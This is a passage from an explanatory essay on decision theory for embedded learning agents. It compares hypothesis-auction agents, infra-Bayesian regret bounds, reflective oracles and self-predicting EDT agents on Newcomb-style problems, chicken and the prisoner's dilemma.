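| 5 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | $10, 1 |

From day 5 on, B bids 1 and gets 1, while A never bids more than 0.9, so the agent keeps taking the $10. The 2016 agent could take the $5 forever because a rich trader bet that the $10 would pay nothing, and those bets lapsed. In the auction, a hypothesis can only promise a reward for the option it recommends, so it cannot bet against the other option. It loses wealth if the agent follows its recommendation and the promise turns out false.

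A hypothesis that makes false promises is still tested occasionally. Suppose the best option yields a reward of 0.6, and a hypothesis promises 0.9 for an option that yields 0.3. Once an accurate hypothesis can bid 0.6, the false one must bid at least that much to win and gets back only 0.3, so it loses at least 0.3 per win. If its allowance is 1/t on day t, it receives about 14 in the first million days, enough for fewer than 50 wins. Each test lowers its record by 0.6, the gap between the promised and actual reward, so the agent may reject it on all the other days.

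Like ADT, this agent favours the candidate that promises the most, so it discovers exaggerated promises by acting on them. ADT's original reality filter checks what an embedder predicts for the agent, so an embedder can pass even if it is badly wrong about the strategy it recommends. The auction instead checks whether the agent gets what a hypothesis promised when it does what the hypothesis recommends. Appel's combined filter of October 2018 comes close to this, but it compares two of the inductor's estimates, whereas the auction uses real rewards. Unlike the auction, the filter also needs a tolerance that shrinks at a suitable rate, and nobody knows how to choose that rate.

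The method also works with an infinite list of hypotheses. Suppose hypothesis number i gets an allowance of 1/(t · i²) on day t, so that day's allowances total about 1.64/t. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so its wealth never falls below zero, and the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance. Over the first million days, that allowance is about 24, an average of 0.000024 a day. An endless series of hypotheses therefore can't keep the agent pressing a shock button by each promising a reward from the next press.

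### What these agents achieve alone and in games

Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the hypotheses run in time proportional to g(t), the agent needs only time proportional to g(t) · q(t), where q can grow extremely slowly. The agent generally can't run within the hypotheses' own time limit, because a hypothesis could then calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever its own estimate of its reward was below 1, and could never test it, because it would never choose the recommended option.

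The next theorem is about guaranteed payoffs. Suppose one option pays at least L_t whenever the agent takes it, and an efficient program can identify that option and calculate L_t. Then the agent's long-run average payoff is at least the average of L_t. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a payoff of L_t. The option never pays less than predicted, so the agent can reject the hypothesis on only finitely many days. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is at least L_t, and the agent doesn't overestimate. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the agent therefore learns to take the certain 1/2. In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, taking one box always pays $1,000,000, so the agent learns to do that, as a follower of EDT would.

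A similar theorem covers options whose payoffs look random to any program with the agent's computing power. If such an option has an average payoff of μ, the agent's long-run average payoff is at least μ. The agent therefore learns to treat distant binary digits of π as worth 0.5, as a logical inductor does.

When two of these agents play a game every day, each gets at least as much in the long run as its best single move guarantees against any opponent. Swerving guarantees 0.8 in chicken, so two of these agents can't crash every day, and they can't average 0.729, which is what Appel suspected two ADT agents would average.

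For any outcome that gives both players more than they can guarantee alone, Oesterheld and colleagues construct two agents that satisfy the theory and whose play comes arbitrarily close to that outcome. Two drivers could take turns going straight and average 0.9. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents could cooperate nearly every day and average almost 2 each, although each cares only about that day's reward.

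The construction depends on when the agents run their tests. On most days both follow the agreed pattern. On rare days, one agent tests the hypotheses that promise more, and the other makes the move that hurts the tester most. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3 is therefore tested only when the other agent defects too, so it receives 1 and fails. Rational agents of this kind can thus cooperate, but the same method with a different pattern also supports outcomes barely better than mutual defection, so the theory doesn't predict which outcome they reach.

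It also gives the wrong result in ASP, as the theorem on guaranteed payoffs implies. Suppose a hypothesis has time to calculate the prediction p by running the predictor's program. It can recommend both boxes and promise exactly $1,000,000p + $1,000, scaled to between 0 and 1. Taking both boxes always pays the promised amount, so the agent must average at least as much. Taking one box always pays $1,000 less, so the agent has to take both boxes on nearly all days. Once the predictor learns this, the agent's income falls towards $1,000 a day. The argument doesn't apply to an infallible predictor, because the hypotheses can't calculate the agent's choice.

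For a similar reason, the agent refuses to pay for a digit of π that its hypotheses can calculate. It also looks only one day ahead, as ADT does, so it can't learn to avoid an act that lowers the next day's reward.

### Infra-Bayesian decision theory

The incomplete models Kosoy had in mind in 2019 became the basis of infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Appel. An ordinary model gives a probability to every outcome of every act. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy argue that an agent in the physical world can rarely have an exact such model among its candidates, because the world is far more complex than the agent. They describe a household robot that can use ordinary probabilities to predict fairly well how objects behave, but can only narrow down what people might do.

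An infra-Bayesian model M therefore assigns each act a a set M(a) of probability distributions. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The agent values an act by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set:

f_M(a) = min_{μ in M(a)} E_μ[r]

Under M, the most the agent can guarantee itself is the highest f_M(a).

Kosoy applied this to a repeated version of XOR blackmail in the 2019 exchange. Suppose again that termites have a 1% chance and cost $1,000,000, and that the letter asks for $1,000. Two incomplete models both fit everything the agent can observe:

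- In one model, the chance of termites is 1% whatever the agent does, and letters may come at any time. A policy of refusing limits the expected loss to $10,000.
- In the other, there are no termites if a letter comes and the agent pays. The model leaves open whether a letter comes. In the worst case none does, and the agent loses $1,000,000.

The agent follows the model with the better guarantee and refuses to pay. ADT pays in this problem if its list includes an embedder in which the letter has already been delivered at the start. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this because it evaluates a policy across the whole round, including the case where no letter comes.

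The same reasoning leads the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Under a model in which the contents depend on the agent's act, taking one box has a guaranteed value of $990,000. If the model instead makes the contents independent of the act and leaves them unspecified, the best guarantee is $1,000, for taking both boxes. Under a model in which the opaque box is always full, taking both would yield $1,001,000, but an agent that acts on that model soon finds the opaque box empty.

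### What the 2025 regret bounds prove

Appel and Kosoy measure an agent's regret against a model M over T rounds as

Reg(M, T) = max_θ (T · max_a f_M(a) − expected total reward in θ)

where θ ranges over every environment consistent with M, including hostile ones that react to the agent's past acts. Several models can be true at once, as in XOR blackmail. An agent with low regret against all of them earns, on average, close to the best guarantee that any true model offers. This is a more cautious version of ADT's optimism, since the agent aims for the most promising true model but counts only what that model guarantees.

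The agent gets its forecasts from a prediction market partly inspired by logical induction. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts keep falling outside its sets. Another bettor profits if the market overstates rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, which limits how much any of them can win and therefore how wrong the forecasts can be. With n models and a permitted failure probability of δ, the total error measured against a true model is at most

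ln(2n/δ)

For δ = 0.01 this is about 12 with a thousand models and about 19 with a million.

An agent with accurate forecasts can still choose badly if it never tries the acts that would distinguish its models. Appel and Kosoy measure this difficulty with a "decision-estimation coefficient", which is roughly the reward an agent may have to give up, even with the best mix of acts, because it can't yet rule out models within a margin ε of its current forecasts. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the total forecasting errors grow slowly enough, the agent's regret grows no faster than T^c for some c below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

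They apply this to reinforcement learning in repeated episodes with a finite number of states and acts. Over T episodes, regret grows roughly as √T, compared with T^(2/3) in the best earlier bound. For a million episodes, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. An agent can also choose a policy for a whole episode, so it can account for how one act affects later rewards in that episode.

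This bounds the agent's losses after a given number of rounds, which ADT never did. The designer also has to specify less, because a true model may be vague about most of the world. But at least one model on the list has to be true, and a vague model may guarantee very little. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Their bounds don't solve ASP. If the payoff depends on the day's prediction p, taking one box guarantees nothing, because p may be zero, while taking both guarantees at least $1,000. An agent can therefore take both boxes every day and have no regret by this measure while earning only $1,000 a day. Treating a long run of days as one round helps only if the predictor learns from past choices, since always taking one box then guarantees most of the money.

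Counterfactual mugging is harder still, because the agent never sees what Omega would have done if the digit had been different. Kosoy acknowledged in 2019 that incomplete models fail there, and suggested letting the agent make commitments whose effects it can observe. Demski worried that the agent would make foolish commitments before it knew enough. Kosoy answered that commitments should expire after a finite time, and thought the agent might be able to choose that time itself. Neither had worked out how the agent would choose it, and Demski compared the difficulty to choosing the early day in policy selection.

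### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

Games between learning agents raise another problem, because each agent needs beliefs about a program that has beliefs about it. Suppose each player starts with a list of strategies the other might use. One player's best response may be missing from the other's list. Adding it changes the other player's beliefs, and so his best response, which may then be missing from her list. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, because each player's beliefs must give some probability to the strategy the other really uses. ADT had a similar difficulty in the game of chicken, where an embedder is accurate only if its second driver is exactly the program that drives the other car.

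Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced a tool for this, the reflective oracle, in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, it avoids contradictions by answering at random where necessary. In the version used in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), a program can query the oracle about whether a given program gives a certain output with probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may randomise if the probability equals p.

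A program with two possible outputs, α and β, queries the oracle about whether it will output α with probability above 1/2. It outputs β if the answer is yes and α if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle must return yes half the time, which makes the program output α with probability exactly 1/2. The price of L_t settled near 80 cents for much the same reason.

Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a program with access to such an oracle can carry out. This class contains all computable strategies and the best responses to beliefs about the class, so it needs no further additions. They prove that, in games whose rules the players know, players with such beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

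They also cover players who don't know the rules. These players use Thompson sampling, picking a model at random according to its current probability and following the best strategy for it. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response goes to 1. Two such drivers can't settle into crashing every day, since either would do better by swerving.

The oracle can be chosen so that a program approximates its answers ever more closely, although nobody can tell how close the approximation is at any given time. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rates this approach as excellent when combined with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, but identifies the agent's unbounded computation as the main limitation. The approach therefore doesn't cover the computationally limited agents that ADT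 was meant to guide.

### Agents that predict themselves

In a Nash equilibrium, each player treats the other's strategy as fixed, as CDT does. Two identical programs playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma therefore both defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gets a different result by making the agent uncertain about itself.

Their agent considers a range of possible "universes". Each universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's own acts as well as for everything it observes. When the agent considers an act a, it updates its beliefs as if it had seen itself take that act:

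w(λ | a) = w(λ) · λ(a) / Σ_κ w(κ) · κ(a)

Here w(λ) is the agent's current probability for universe λ, λ(a) is the probability of act a in that universe, and the sum covers all universes κ. The agent then takes the act with the highest expected reward under the updated beliefs, which is a form of EDT.

Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a program much like itself. It assigns a probability of 45% to universes where both cooperate, 45% to universes where both defect, and 5% to each of the two cases where only one cooperates. If the agent cooperates, the other program cooperates with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. If the agent defects, the other program defects with probability 0.9, so defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The agent therefore cooperates. An agent that ignored the correlation between the two choices would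 assign the other program a 50% chance of cooperating either way, value cooperation at 1 and defection at 2, and defect.

Under ADT, the designer would have to supply the link by listing an embedder that puts the same act in both places. Meulemans and colleagues derive it from a preference for simple universes. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so the agent gives it a higher probability from the start. They prove that with such beliefs, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This is the closest any of these theories comes to generating a suitable embedder, but the amount of information can be very small, and the theorem alone doesn't ensure that the link is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

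The paper's convergence theorem requires the agent to give the real universe, including the agent itself, positive probability. The agent's predictions of its own actions and observations then converge to the true probabilities. To meet this condition, the paper uses either a reflective oracle or a new construction, the "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can reason about programs that use the same predictor. The paper proves that such a predictor exists.

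Meulemans and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as if the agent's acts determined which universe it lives in. When the agent considers an act, it rules out the universes where it wouldn't take that act, and it prefers acts for which the remaining universes are rewarding. ADT similarly chooses the most promising embedder, but this agent weights each universe by its probability instead of following only the best one. It also counts later rewards, so it can learn that working today reduces tomorrow's income.

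The old problem with untaken acts remains. To avoid dividing by zero, the agent must give every possible history a positive probability, for example by including a universe where everything happens at random. But the convergence theorem covers only the acts the agent takes. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose that the $10 pays nothing in nearly all the universes where the agent takes it. The agent then takes the $5, correctly predicts that it will keep doing so, and never finds out what the $10 pays. So the general result for games is that agents approach a "subjective" equilibrium, where each does the best it can by its own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues need extra conditions to show that those beliefs are also right about untaken acts.

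They set aside functional decision theory and a version of EDT that evaluates whole policies, partly because both are hard to express for sequences of choices. Their agent therefore refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging once it knows the digit. In ASP, if the agent has already worked out the prediction, its beliefs about the money no longer depend on whether it considers taking one box or two, so it takes both.
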